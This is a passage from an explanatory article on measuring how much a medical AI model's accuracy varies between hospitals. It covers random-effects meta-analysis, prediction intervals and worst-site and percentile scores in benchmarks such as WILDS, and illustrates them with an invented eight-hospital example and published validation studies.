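| G | 500 | 0.84 | 1.658 | 0.015 |
| H | 500 | 0.74 | 1.046 | 0.010 |

The logits have a mean of 1.944, which converts back to an accuracy of 0.87. Their variance is 0.197, and the average sampling variance is 0.012, so sampling error accounts for about 6% of the variance. Subtracting it leaves a tau-squared of 0.185, which gives a tau of 0.43.

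Tau is easier to interpret after converting it back to accuracy. In a bell curve, about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so about two-thirds of hospitals should have a true accuracy between 0.82 and 0.91.

This calculation gives every hospital the same weight. A standard random-effects analysis weights each hospital by 1/(*sᵢ*² + *τ*²), but this would make little difference here. Hospital A tested eight times as many patients as Hospital F but would get only about 9% more weight, because *τ*² is much larger than either hospital's sampling variance. When hospitals differ this much, the random-effects mean is close to the site average.

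### How I-squared differs from tau-squared

Many papers report I-squared instead of tau-squared. I-squared is the percentage of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between sites rather than sampling error. In the example, it is roughly 0.185/0.197, or 94%.

I-squared depends on how many patients the hospitals tested. With ten times as many patients at each hospital and the same true scores, sampling variance would fall to a tenth and I-squared would rise to about 99%. With a tenth as many patients, I-squared would be about 61%. Tau would be 0.43 in all three cases, and a ninth hospital would face the same risk. Riley and colleagues warn that I-squared can mislead when the test samples are large and prefer a prediction interval.

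I-squared can therefore be high when the differences between very large hospitals are trivial, and low when the differences between small hospitals are serious. It helps in judging whether chance alone could explain the variation, but it doesn't measure how large the differences are, which is what a buyer needs to know. Reviewers still rely on it. For example, *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Predictive Performance*, which covers stroke and bleeding models for patients with kidney disease, pools AUROCs on the logit scale but quantifies their heterogeneity with I-squared.

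### The confidence interval and the prediction interval

The 95% confidence interval shows how precisely mean performance can be estimated from the eight hospitals. The standard error of the mean logit is √(0.197/8), or 0.157. The interval extends 2.36 standard errors on each side of the mean, using the *t* distribution with seven degrees of freedom. It runs from 1.57 to 2.32, or 0.83 to 0.91 in accuracy. This is much wider than the site average's sampling error of 0.005 would suggest, because that error is calculated as if these eight hospitals were the only ones of interest. The confidence interval also accounts for the fact that eight other hospitals might have given a different mean.

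The whole confidence interval lies above the minimum of 0.80, but Hospital H is below it. There is no contradiction, since the confidence interval concerns the mean and H is one hospital. A ninth hospital needs the prediction interval. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance*, give the formula as

mean ± *t* × √(*τ*² + SE²)

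where SE is the standard error of the mean and *t* comes from the *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. Tau-squared is there because the new hospital's true score will differ from the mean, and SE² because the mean is itself an estimate. Analysts use the *t* distribution instead of the usual 1.96 because tau-squared is uncertain too.

With eight hospitals, *t* is 2.45. The square root of 0.185 + 0.025 is 0.458, so the interval is 1.944 ± 1.121, or 0.82 to 3.07. Converted back to accuracy, the 95% prediction interval runs from 0.70 to 0.96. The same calculation on raw accuracies gives an interval of 0.72 to 1.01, which has an impossible upper limit.

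The interval is for the model's true accuracy at the new hospital. If that hospital ran its own test on 100 patients, sampling error would widen the range for the observed score to about 0.65 to 0.96. A low score in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that the model fails there.

Testing at more hospitals narrows the confidence interval towards a single point, but the prediction interval still has to cover the real differences between hospitals. With very many hospitals and the same mean and tau, the prediction interval would settle at about 0.75 to 0.94.

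### The chance of falling below a minimum

A hospital that requires a minimum accuracy can use the same quantities to estimate the risk that the model will fall below it. If the minimum is 0.80, its value on the logit scale is 1.386, which is 0.558 below the mean. Dividing 0.558 by 0.458 gives 1.22, and a *t* distribution with six degrees of freedom has about 13% of its area more than 1.22 below its center. The chance that the model's true accuracy at a ninth hospital is below 0.80 is therefore about 13%.

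Counting gives almost the same answer, because one hospital in eight (12.5%) failed. If Hospital H had scored 0.79 instead of 0.74, the count would still be one in eight, but the calculated chance would fall to about 8%, because the calculation takes account of how badly H did and how close the other hospitals came to the minimum. However, the calculated chance depends on the assumption that hospitals' scores follow a bell curve.

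A hospital may need a model to pass on several measures at once. Snell and colleagues extend the random-effects model to cover discrimination, calibration and the correlation between them, so they can estimate the chance that a model will meet both requirements in a new population. Multiplying the two separate chances would be wrong if populations where the model ranks patients well also tend to be those where its predicted risks are too close to the average, or too extreme.

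### Blood clots and breast cancer

Riley and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Its developers tested it in 12 studies with about 10,000 patients. To measure calibration, they divided the number of clots the model predicted by the number that occurred. The average ratio was 1.02, almost perfect, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32. The prediction interval was 0.38 to 2.72, so in a new population the model might predict anywhere from 38 to 272 clots for every 100 that occur. The prediction interval for AUROC was 0.64 to 0.73, which is mediocre but much more consistent than the calibration.

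In their 2016 paper, Snell and colleagues analyzed almost the same data to see whether a better choice of baseline risk would help. Their model used only sex, recent surgery or bed rest, and calf swelling. They left out one study at a time and tried three ways of setting the model's intercept, which determines the overall level of its predictions.

| Source of the intercept | Mean expected/observed ratio | 95% prediction interval | Tau (log scale) | I-squared |
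|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other studies | 1.02 | 0.41 to 2.54 | 0.391 | 97% |
| A study with a similar rate of clots | 0.97 | 0.62 to 1.53 | 0.195 | 89% |
| The new study's own patients | 1.09 | 1.04 to 1.14 | 0.001 | 0% |

Borrowing the intercept from a similar study halved tau but lowered I-squared only from 97% to 89%, so someone reading only I-squared would have missed most of the improvement.

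Re-estimating the intercept from the new study's patients, a simple form of recalibration, almost eliminated the variation, though the model still predicted slightly too many clots. The interval is narrow partly because the researchers estimated the intercept and checked the predictions on the same patients. A hospital would estimate it on past patients and use the model on future ones, so it should expect somewhat more error.

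Recalibrating the intercept did not make this a good model, because AUROC barely changed and the *calibration slope* still varied widely. The slope shows whether differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk. A slope of 1 is ideal; below 1, the model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. The average slope was 0.98, but the prediction interval ran from 0.60 to 1.35. Snell and colleagues estimated only a 3% chance that a new population would have both an AUROC of at least 0.7 and a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. With looser requirements, an AUROC of at least 0.65 and a slope between 0.8 and 1.2, the chance was 73%.

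The same paper includes a more successful example, a model that predicts death among women with breast cancer. The data covered 7,435 women in eight countries. AUROC averaged 0.71, with a prediction interval of 0.66 to 0.76. Without recalibration, the calibration slope averaged 0.99 but had a prediction interval of 0.41 to 1.58. Recalibrating the baseline death rate in each country narrowed this interval to 0.93 to 1.08 and raised the chance of meeting the stricter pair of requirements from 22% to 67%. Excluding the country with by far the worst slope, instead of recalibrating, raised the chance only to 32%, so that country did not account for most of the problem.

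### Heart failure in 225 general practices

Twelve studies or eight countries give only a rough estimate of tau. *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models* (Takada, Nijman and colleagues, 2021) used records from 225 English general practices, covering about 870,000 people, 43,987 of whom developed heart failure. The researchers built eight models, tested them by leaving out one practice at a time, and combined the 225 results in a random-effects analysis.

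A model with eight ordinary predictors, such as age, sex and body mass index, had a mean AUROC of 0.808. The confidence interval was 0.804 to 0.812, so the mean was estimated precisely. The prediction interval was twelve times as wide, from 0.756 to 0.852. Tau was 0.156 on the logit scale, about a third of its value in the invented example.

Takada and colleagues measured calibration by dividing observed cases by expected cases, the reverse of the ratio used for blood clots. The mean ratio was 0.95, with a prediction interval of 0.64 to 1.41. Although the mean is close to 1, applying the threshold calculation to these figures gives about a 28% chance that a new practice would have fewer than 80 or more than 125 cases for every 100 the model predicted.

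The spread can also help developers choose between models. A more complicated version, with 66 coefficients instead of eight, had almost the same mean AUROC, 0.806. But its performance was slightly less consistent, with a tau of 0.180 instead of 0.156 and a wider prediction interval for the ratio of observed to expected cases, 0.57 to 1.53. The comparison may be a little unfair to the complicated model. More than 60% of the values for smoking, body mass index, creatinine and cholesterol were missing, and the researchers filled them in by a method that left out the curved relationships and interactions the complicated model was meant to find. But they also found no benefit from complexity in a second dataset of stroke patients with few missing values.

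### Emergency surgery in seven hospitals

Most developers have far fewer sites. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications* (Kokkinakis, Kritsotakis and colleagues, 2023) covers 633 patients who had emergency abdominal surgery at 11 hospitals in Greece and Cyprus. The model had an AUROC of 0.80 and a reported confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.81. That interval looks too narrow, since only 175 patients had serious complications and sampling error alone would normally give a range of about 0.76 to 0.84.

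Kokkinakis and colleagues then held out one hospital at a time, using the seven that had contributed at least 50 patients. The prediction interval for AUROC was 0.64 to 0.93. They interpret this as adequate discrimination in new hospitals, which is generous because the lower end is close to the blood clot model's. A fairer reading is that the data can't settle whether discrimination would be adequate, since with so few hospitals and so few complications at each, the interval would be wide even if the model's true performance were fairly steady. The researchers found even more variation in calibration and expect some hospitals will need to adjust the model before using it.

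### Does calibration vary more than discrimination?

In all four cases the ranking of patients held up better than the predicted risks did. However, AUROC and a ratio of cases are on different scales, so the widths of their intervals aren't directly comparable. A drop in AUROC from 0.73 to 0.64 is still substantial, because it removes about 40% of the model's advantage over chance. Errors in predicted risk have different practical consequences. A model that predicts 2.7 times as many clots as occur would send many patients for unnecessary scans or treatment, even if it ranked them perfectly.

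Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a much larger body of evidence. Their review, *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations*, covered 112 external tests of three American models that predict heart disease or cardiovascular disease over ten years. On average, only 58 to 79 cases occurred for every 100 predicted, depending on the model and the patients' sex. The size of the error varied substantially between populations, so no single correction would work everywhere. For 17% of people, the average predicted risk in their risk group was above 7.5%, the level at which American guidelines consider preventive treatment, but the observed risk was below it.

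Damen and colleagues found that re-estimating the baseline risk locally, or applying one correction factor to all the predictors, often improved calibration substantially. AUROC improved only with more extensive revision, and then only slightly. Hospitals with records of their own patients' outcomes can therefore correct much of the variation in calibration. Changing the baseline won't help where the model ranks patients badly, because moving every prediction up or down together leaves their order the same.

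### Too few hospitals

The prediction interval is least reliable when only a few hospitals have tested the model. The formula requires at least three hospitals. With three, *t* is 12.7, and the interval is usually too wide to be useful. *t* falls to 3.2 with five hospitals and 1.97 with 225.

A larger multiplier can't fully make up for a poor estimate of tau. In the invented example, the estimate is 0.43, but values from about 0.27 to 0.90 are compatible with the data. If we treat the mean as known, the chance of an accuracy below 0.80 is about 2% at the low end of that range and 27% at the high end. The 13% figure is a reasonable middle value but very uncertain.

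The estimate also depends on which hospitals took part. Without Hospital H, the other seven give a tau of 0.25, a prediction interval of 0.80 to 0.94 and a 3% chance that a new hospital falls below the minimum. H's observed accuracy of 0.74 is well below that interval. With few sites, tau is also often estimated as zero, because chance variation can easily be as large as the observed differences. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) advises assuming that some real variation remains even when the estimate is zero.

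Using the *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom is partly a convention. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes it as an "ad hoc modification", and Mátrai and colleagues find no convincing theoretical basis for it. Software defaults differ, and one popular package uses 1.96 instead. That would change the interval in the example from 0.70–0.96 to 0.74–0.94, so a paper should state which method it used.

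According to Mátrai and colleagues, the standard interval includes a new site's true value too rarely when there are few studies, but an alternative, the parametric bootstrap, includes it at the right rate on average with as few as three. The bootstrap draws thousands of plausible values of tau-squared, simulates a new site's true score for each, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the simulated scores. This directly accounts for uncertainty about tau. A Bayesian analysis does too, and it can also use outside knowledge, such as how much similar models have varied between hospitals. Higgins and colleagues favored this approach for prediction but warned that its results can depend on the analyst's starting assumptions. With five hospitals, those assumptions may affect the results more than the data do.

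### What 95% coverage means

The 95% in a 95% prediction interval is the average share of hospitals the interval would contain if the whole study were repeated many times, each with a new set of test sites. Mátrai and colleagues show that a single interval does not necessarily contain 95% of all hospitals. When there are few sites, most intervals contain nearly all the true values and a minority contain far fewer than 95%, which can still average out to 95%.

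A hospital reading one published interval can't tell whether that interval is too narrow. The seven hospitals without H show how an unlucky set of sites could produce one that is. Testing at more sites brings the intervals' coverage closer to 95%. Until then, buyers are better off treating the limits as approximate.

The random-effects model also treats the scores as independent, but leave-one-hospital-out scores are not. Leaving out one of 225 practices hardly changes the trained AI model, so the results are close to 225 tests of the same model. When there are only seven hospitals, part of the variation in scores may come from differences between the seven trained models.

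### When true scores don't follow a bell curve

The assumption of normality is easy to defend for sampling error, because averages over many patients tend towards a bell curve. True scores across hospitals may not follow one, and Snell and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that analysts usually assume they do for convenience. For example, if a model works well with most scanners and badly with one make, true scores will form two clusters, which a single bell curve will describe poorly.

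This matters more for the prediction interval than for the mean, because the interval depends on the tails of the curve, and the chance of a hospital scoring below a minimum depends entirely on the lower tail. The logit scale reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, and the problem is hard to check for with few sites. Hospital H is about two standard deviations below the mean of the logits. It could be at the ordinary lower end of a bell curve or belong to a separate group of hospitals where the model fails, and eight scores are too few to tell which.

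Some methods rely less on the bell curve. The ensemble method, one of those Mátrai and colleagues tested, moves each observed score slightly towards the mean to remove the effect of sampling error, then takes the interval from the percentiles of the adjusted scores. This preserves a skewed or clustered pattern if there are enough sites to reveal one. With only eight sites, the lower limit can't be below H's adjusted accuracy of about 0.74, so the interval for a ninth hospital can never extend below the results already seen.

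## How machine learning benchmarks score the weakest sites

A prediction interval estimates how badly a model might do at untested hospitals. Machine learning benchmarks more often score the tested sites directly, and some report the low end of those scores instead of the average. The *worst-site score* is the lowest score among the tested sites, which is 0.74 at Hospital H for the invented model. The *tenth-percentile score* is the score that 90% of sites exceed.

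### How WILDS chooses a score

For each WILDS dataset, Koh and colleagues normally report the average score when the test sites are new (domain generalization) and the worst group's score when the test sites also appear in training (subpopulation shift). This division is reasonable because a list of demographic groups is fixed, and a model that fails one of them will keep failing the same people. Test hospitals are usually a sample of the places that might use the model, so their average score helps estimate how it would perform at the others.

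Four of the ten datasets mix the two problems, and each has its own scoring rule. PovertyMap, for example, asks models to estimate household wealth in new countries from satellite images. Its score is the lower of two correlations between estimated and true wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. Py150 tests code completion in new software projects but scores only the names of classes and methods, because programmers mostly use autocomplete for those.

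The table shows four datasets with different rules. The models are the 2021 baselines, which were trained in the ordinary way to minimize average error over all training examples.

| Dataset | Task | Test sites or groups | Average accuracy | Score that WILDS uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | 16 overlapping groups | 92.2% | 56.0% (worst group) |
| FMoW | Identify land use from satellite images | 5 world regions | 53.0% | 32.3% (worst region) |
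| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | 1,334 reviewers | 71.9% | 53.8% (tenth percentile) |
| GlobalWheat | Find heads of wheat in photographs | 21 photography sessions | 51.2% | 51.2% (mean over sessions) |

CivilComments groups comments by which of eight identities they mention, such as female, Muslim or Black, and by whether they are toxic. The baseline correctly classified only 57.4% of toxic comments that mentioned religions other than Christianity or Islam. Koh and colleagues split the groups by toxicity because a model can be equally accurate on comments about two identities but wrongly flag non-toxic comments about one of them much more often. Similarly, a model can be equally accurate at two hospitals but miss far more sick patients at one of them.

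For FMoW, the baseline model was trained on images taken before 2013. On other images from the same years, it averaged 59.7%, with 58.3% in the worst region. On images from 2013 to 2016, the average was almost unchanged at 59.5%, but the worst-region score fell to 48.9%, a serious problem that the average did not reveal. On images from 2016 onwards, the average was 53.0%. The worst region, Africa, scored 32.3%, while the other four scored between 55% and 60%.

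On the earlier images, accuracy in Africa was 69.1%, close to the best of any region, so those results gave no sign that it would later be the weakest. Africa had little training data, but so did Oceania, which had the highest accuracy in the later period. Koh and colleagues suspect that accuracy in Africa fell partly because its mix of buildings is different, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes. When they replaced half the training images with newer ones, the worst-region score rose to 48.6%. Most of the failure therefore came from the gap between the training and test images, not from African images being harder to classify.

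GlobalWheat tests models on new sites, so its score is a mean across sessions. Each session counts equally because some have many more images than others. Koh and colleagues chose not to use the worst session's score because some sessions are harder than others. They report each session separately for half of the test images, where the mean was 49.6% and the scores ranged from 16.0% to 77.1%. The two lowest scores came from one site in Arizona, where the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat. Even a model trained on images from the test sessions scored only 48.9% and 34.7% on these two.

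That is a good reason to use the mean when comparing training methods, since no method may be able to do well in Arizona. But it doesn't justify using the mean to decide whether to use the model there, because a hospital with difficult patients still needs to know that the model fails on them. Difficulty also explains only part of the result in Arizona, because training on images from the same sessions raised the two scores by 31 and 19 points.

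### Progress since 2021

Some scores have risen a lot since these models were tested. *AutoFT* (2024) lists a worst-region score of 42.8% on FMoW for a later method that used the same type of network as the baseline. Its own method reached 51.8% with a larger network, pretrained on images and their captions. It also uses up to 1,000 labeled images from 2013–2016 to decide how to train, so the gain doesn't come from the larger network alone. On another WILDS dataset, where models identify animals in photographs from new camera traps, the *AutoFT* method scores 52.0, compared with the baseline's 31.0. That score, macro F1, gives every species equal weight but doesn't single out the worst cameras.

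The gap between the average and the worst region has been harder to close. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that a smaller pretrained network scored 69.2% on images from the training years and 42.8% in the worst region. Both scores are about ten points above the 2021 baseline, so the gap narrowed only from 27 points to 26. A much simpler method, which penalizes changes to the network, gave the same two scores. Researchers still use the worst-region score, and *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports it alongside the average over regions.

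### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a model to do well on its worst group. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, where loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Group DRO instead minimizes the largest group average. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it raises the weights of the groups with high losses, then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted total.

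Suppose 95% of the training examples belong to a group with a loss of 0.20 and the other 5% to a group with a loss of 1.00. The overall average is 0.24. Now suppose a change to the network would cut the small group's loss to 0.60 but raise the large group's to 0.25. Ordinary training would not make this change, because the average would rise to about 0.27, but group DRO would, because the largest group loss would fall from 1.00 to 0.60.

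On CivilComments, Group DRO raised the worst-group score from 56.0% to 70.0% but lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.9%. Koh and colleagues got a worst-group score of 69.2% just by training the network on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the class imbalance, and the remaining 0.8 points are well within the variation between training runs.

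Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on the other nine datasets. It scored 47.9% on GlobalWheat, compared with 51.2% for ordinary training, and 30.8% on FMoW, compared with 32.3%. For FMoW, the researchers used years as the training groups, so the algorithm optimized for the worst year while the benchmark scored the worst region. More generally, the algorithm gives more weight to hospitals where the model does badly, but only if they supplied training data, so a better result at the worst training hospital may not carry over to a new one.

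### The worst-site score falls as hospitals are added

A developer who tests a model at more hospitals should expect a lower worst-site score, even if the model is no worse, because the lowest of a hundred scores will usually be lower than the lowest of five.

The bell curve fitted to the eight invented hospitals shows the size of the effect. On the logit scale, its mean is 1.944 and tau is 0.43. The lowest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below. The table converts these to accuracies. The last column takes the fitted curve at face value, which puts about 10% of hospitals below the minimum of 0.80. (The earlier estimate of 13% also allowed for uncertainty about the curve.)

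| Hospitals tested | Typical worst true accuracy | Chance that at least one is below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.76 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.70 | Over 99% |

A purchasing rule that rejects any model that scores below 0.80 at any tested hospital would therefore penalize developers for testing more thoroughly. A developer who tested this model at five hospitals would pass 60% of the time, while one who tested it at 20 would pass 13% of the time.

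Worst-site scores are mostly comparable within a benchmark because every method is tested at the same sites. FMoW, for example, always has five regions, so a higher worst-region score is an improvement on those regions. But when different developers have tested two products at different numbers of hospitals, a buyer can't compare the worst-site scores without restricting the comparison to hospitals that tested both.

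### Small hospitals look worst by chance

Sampling error lowers the worst-site score further, because the lowest observed score tends to come from a site where the model performs poorly and chance has also lowered the result. Small sites have the largest sampling errors, so they are the most likely to come last.

If a model had a true accuracy of exactly 0.87 at each of 20 hospitals, and each hospital tested it on 50 patients, the lowest score would typically be about 0.78 by chance alone. About two times in three, at least one hospital would score below 0.80, even though none of them has a real problem.

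Some GlobalWheat sessions are small enough for this to matter. One Australian session has only 16 test images, and 88% of them contain no wheat heads. An empty image scores 100% if the model detects nothing and 0% if it detects anything, so a few false detections change the session's score a lot. Across three training runs, the Australian session's score had a standard deviation of 14.4 points, compared with 1.4 for the largest session.

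To enlarge the small groups in the CivilComments dataset, Koh and colleagues tripled the size of the original test set and merged several small identities, so every group has at least 500 comments. In the smallest group, which has 520, an accuracy near 57% has a standard error of about two points. They left out comments that mention mental illness because there were too few to measure accurately. A minimum group size makes the worst-group score more reliable but excludes the smallest groups from it. Kokkinakis and colleagues similarly excluded hospitals with fewer than 50 patients from their surgical results.

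*Shrinkage* is a statistical correction that keeps the small sites. It moves each observed score towards the mean, and moves imprecise scores the most. On the logit scale,

adjusted score = mean + *B* × (observed score − mean), where *B* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

and *s*² is the site's sampling variance. Hospital H tested 500 patients, so *B* is 0.95 and its accuracy moves only from 0.74 to 0.75. If H had tested 50 patients and got the same 0.74, *B* would be 0.64 and the adjusted accuracy would be just under 0.80. The correction therefore leaves the well-measured failure almost unchanged but treats the poorly measured one as borderline. (The ensemble method for prediction intervals moves scores slightly less, because it has to preserve the spread between hospitals.)

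Shrinkage relies on the estimate of tau and on the assumption that H belongs to the same population as the other hospitals. If H has a scanner on which the model fails, moving its score towards the mean of hospitals with other scanners understates the failure. When a small hospital comes last, testing more patients there is better than any adjustment. Shrinkage also doesn't stop the worst-site score from falling as hospitals are added, since the lowest true accuracy falls too.

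### Tenth-percentile scores

A percentile doesn't drift downwards in this way as more hospitals are tested. The tenth percentile of the fitted distribution is an accuracy of about 0.80, and apart from chance, the result should be the same whether a test covers 50 hospitals or 500. Testing more hospitals makes the estimate more precise.

For Amazon reviews, WILDS treats each reviewer as a site and reports accuracy at the tenth percentile. The baseline's accuracy ranged from 12% to 100% across 1,334 reviewers. The worst score would be of little use, because it may come from someone whose star ratings have little to do with what they write. Koh and colleagues took the percentile from research on *federated learning*, in which many devices or institutions train one model without pooling their data. Researchers in that field commonly report performance at several percentiles of users.

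Small samples still affect a percentile. Each Amazon reviewer supplied 75 test reviews. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would put the tenth percentile at 65.4%, against an average of 71.9%. The observed tenth percentile is much lower, at 53.8%, so the model's accuracy really does differ between reviewers. Chance accounts for less than 6.5 points of the observed shortfall, because the variances of the sampling error and the real differences add, rather than their standard deviations. If both are normally distributed, removing the sampling error raises the tenth percentile only to about 55%.

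The differences between training methods on this dataset are tiny. Ordinary training scored 53.8%, Group DRO 53.3%, CORAL 52.9% and invariant risk minimization 52.4%. One review out of 75 equals 1.3 points, so the gap between the best and worst methods is about one review for the reviewer at the tenth percentile.

The main obstacle to using a tenth percentile for hospitals is that it needs many sites. With only eight, the result depends on which rule the software uses. One common rule interpolates between the two lowest scores, 0.74 and 0.84, and gives 0.81. Another takes the lowest score with at least 10% of sites at or below it, which is Hospital H's 0.74. The model is therefore just above the minimum under the first rule and well below it under the second.

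Twenty hospitals are still too few to estimate the tenth percentile reliably. On average, two of them will score below the true tenth percentile, but there is a 12% chance that none will. With the fitted curve, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.85. A hundred hospitals would narrow this range to about 0.78 to 0.82. For example, GlobalWheat has 21 sessions, so the interpolation rule sets its tenth percentile at the third-lowest score, 29.0%, which comes from a session with only 11 images in that half of the test set.

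A percentile also doesn't reflect how badly the sites below it do. Amazon's tenth-percentile score would be the same if the lowest reviewer's score were 50% instead of 12%. Averaging the scores below the percentile is one way to capture this. In the fitted distribution, the worst tenth of hospitals have an average accuracy of about 0.77.

### Quantile risk minimization

Researchers who want a good tenth-percentile score can train for it directly. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue that training for the average allows a model to do badly at many sites, while training for the worst case makes it too cautious about unlikely events. Researchers also can't guarantee worst-case performance unless there are limits on how sites can differ, because the worst possible site may be nothing like the training sites.

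Their method makes the same exchangeability assumption as a random-effects analysis. In medicine, the population of sites could consist of all the hospitals that might adopt the model. A model *f* has some *risk* at each site, meaning its average loss there, so the population of sites gives it a distribution of risks. The method looks for the model with the smallest *α*-quantile of that distribution, which is the smallest *t* for which

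Pr(risk at a new site ≤ *t*) ≥ *α*

If *α* is 0.9, at least 90% of sites have a risk of *t* or less. When risk is the error rate, *t* is one minus the tenth-percentile accuracy. Training with an *α* of 0.5 targets the median site, and raising *α* to 1 makes the model more cautious by targeting the worst site. Financial firms use the same quantity to describe possible losses and call it value at risk.

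The algorithm uses only the training sites, which are often few. It computes the model's risk at each site, replaces each risk with a small bell curve, and adds the curves to get a smooth distribution. It then finds the *α*-quantile and adjusts the network to lower that quantile.

The smoothing allows for sites worse than any seen so far. Without it, the estimated chance of a risk above the highest training risk would be zero. But the width of the small bell curves determines how much worse a new site might be, and the data provide little basis for choosing that width. As *α* approaches 1, the estimated quantile grows without limit, and the algorithm increasingly favors models with the same risk at every training site. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting model relies only on causes of the outcome.

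Eastwood and colleagues also prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the data grow, though they acknowledge that a precise guarantee needs many sites. More patients per site make the estimated risk more accurate, while more sites make the stated probability more accurate. With too few sites, a risk that the algorithm presents as a 90% bound might hold at only 80% of sites.

In their experiments, the algorithm did better than leading methods on colored digits and on datasets from WILDS and DomainBed. DomainBed datasets have only a few domains, so a gain there is evidence that the training method works, but not that the stated probability is right. They also recommend comparing methods on high quantiles of risk as well as on averages. A benchmark could do this for any training method.

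### Fixing the minimum instead of the probability

Quantile risk minimization trains a model for the best performance that a fixed share of sites can reach. A hospital with a minimum standard has the reverse problem, which Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) address in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*. They fix the required performance and train the model to minimize the share of sites that miss it, which in the eight-hospital example is the chance of a deployment failure.

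They share quantile risk minimization's assumption that sites come from one population, but argue that the method is limited because it gives only one answer. If the same symptoms point to different diseases at different hospitals, no single answer can be right at every hospital. Their models can instead return a set of possible diagnoses, which makes it easier to include the right one at every site. A model that always listed every diagnosis would be useless, so their method also tries to keep the sets small.

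Their mathematics shows how hard it is to guarantee performance at new sites through training alone. If sites can differ in any way at all, no number of training sites gives a guarantee that covers every possible model, even for simple linear models with two features. A guarantee becomes possible if the features follow bell curves at every site, with restrictions on how their spread varies. The number of training sites must then grow in proportion to

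*L*² × (*d* + log(*L*/*δ*)) / *ε*²

where *L* is the number of possible diagnoses, *d* is the number of features, *ε* is the tolerated share of failing sites and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. For two diagnoses, ten features, a 10% failure rate and 95% confidence, this comes to about 5,500, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves open.

A finished model can be tested at far fewer sites, because the guarantee has to cover only that model instead of every model the training might have produced. If a model fails at 10 of 100 randomly chosen hospitals that had no part in its development, its estimated failure rate is 10%, with a standard error of three percentage points. This calculation requires no assumption about how the features vary.

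### Quantiles and prediction intervals

A low percentile and the lower end of a prediction interval both describe a level that most new hospitals should exceed. A 95% prediction interval leaves 2.5% of hospitals below it and 2.5% above, so its lower end corresponds to an *α* of 0.975. The tenth percentile corresponds to the lower end of an 80% interval.

In the eight-hospital example, the tenth percentile of the fitted curve is 0.80, and the lower end of the 80% prediction interval is 0.78. At the stricter level, the corresponding values are 0.75 and 0.70. The prediction interval extends lower in both cases because it allows for error in the estimated mean and tau. The fitted curve's percentile ignores that error, which makes it too high when there are only eight hospitals. With hundreds of hospitals, the two values would agree.

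Eastwood and colleagues' smoothing, applied to the eight error rates with the simpler of their two rules for the width of the small bell curves, gives an accuracy of 0.71 at an *α* of 0.975, close to the prediction interval's 0.70. At an *α* of 0.9, it gives 0.77 instead of 0.78 to 0.80. H is one hospital in eight and supplies 12.5% of the smoothed distribution, so the lowest 10% lies mostly within H's small curve. The smoothing doesn't assume that all hospitals follow one bell curve, but with so few hospitals, its result depends heavily on H.

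When there are few test sites, the prediction interval is a better choice than the smoothed quantile for a hospital considering a finished model. The smoothed quantile was designed for training and is estimated from risks at the training sites, where a model usually does better than it would elsewhere. A developer therefore shouldn't quote the quantile from training as a forecast for new hospitals. Applying the same calculation to held-out sites would avoid that problem.

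### The case for the worst-site score

The worst-site score identifies a specific site. Staff at Hospital H can check which scanner they use, how their laboratory prepares samples and which patients the model gets wrong. Tau and percentiles give them nothing comparable to investigate. On FMoW, the worst-region score led Koh and colleagues to look at the mix of buildings in Africa. The average over regions would have caused little concern, because at 51.6% it is close to the ordinary average over images, 53.0%.

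Interpreting the lowest score also requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If a ninth hospital is exchangeable with the first eight and runs a similar test, each of the nine is equally likely to have the lowest score, so before any results are in, the ninth has a one in nine (11%) chance of scoring lowest. With 20 hospitals already tested, the chance for the next one would be about 5%, and with 100, about 1%. The bell curve calculation gives about a 5% chance that a ninth hospital's true accuracy is below H's 0.74. That calculation accounts for how far H is from the rest, but it relies on the bell curve.

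The worst score falls as more hospitals run the test, but it also becomes a safer lower limit. With 29 hospitals, there is a 95% chance that at least one has a true accuracy in the bottom tenth of all hospitals. If each hospital tests enough patients to make sampling error negligible, we can therefore be 95% confident that about 90% of hospitals should exceed the worst site's score, without assuming that accuracy follows a bell curve. With eight hospitals, the confidence is only 57%.

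However, a high worst-site score isn't enough reason to recommend a model. A model with an accuracy of 0.75 at every hospital would beat the invented model on this measure but still fall below the minimum at all of them. Tsibulsky and colleagues similarly point out that a diagnostic system that is 60% accurate for every patient population is stable but may have no practical use.

The weakest site's score is most useful when the test includes every hospital that will use the model. If one health system owns all eight hospitals and plans to use the model only there, it doesn't need to estimate accuracy elsewhere, and it can see that the model isn't safe to use at H. It could install the model at the other seven and keep it out of H until someone finds the cause. A ninth hospital outside the system can't infer its own accuracy from H's 0.74, but it can check whether it uses the same scanner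 or laboratory methods as H or treats similar patients.

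## What published site-by-site results show

Studies that publish a score for each hospital usually find good average performance and a few sites that do much worse. They are less helpful in explaining the low scores, because difficult patients, faulty reference labels and a poor match with the training hospitals can all cause them.

### The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge

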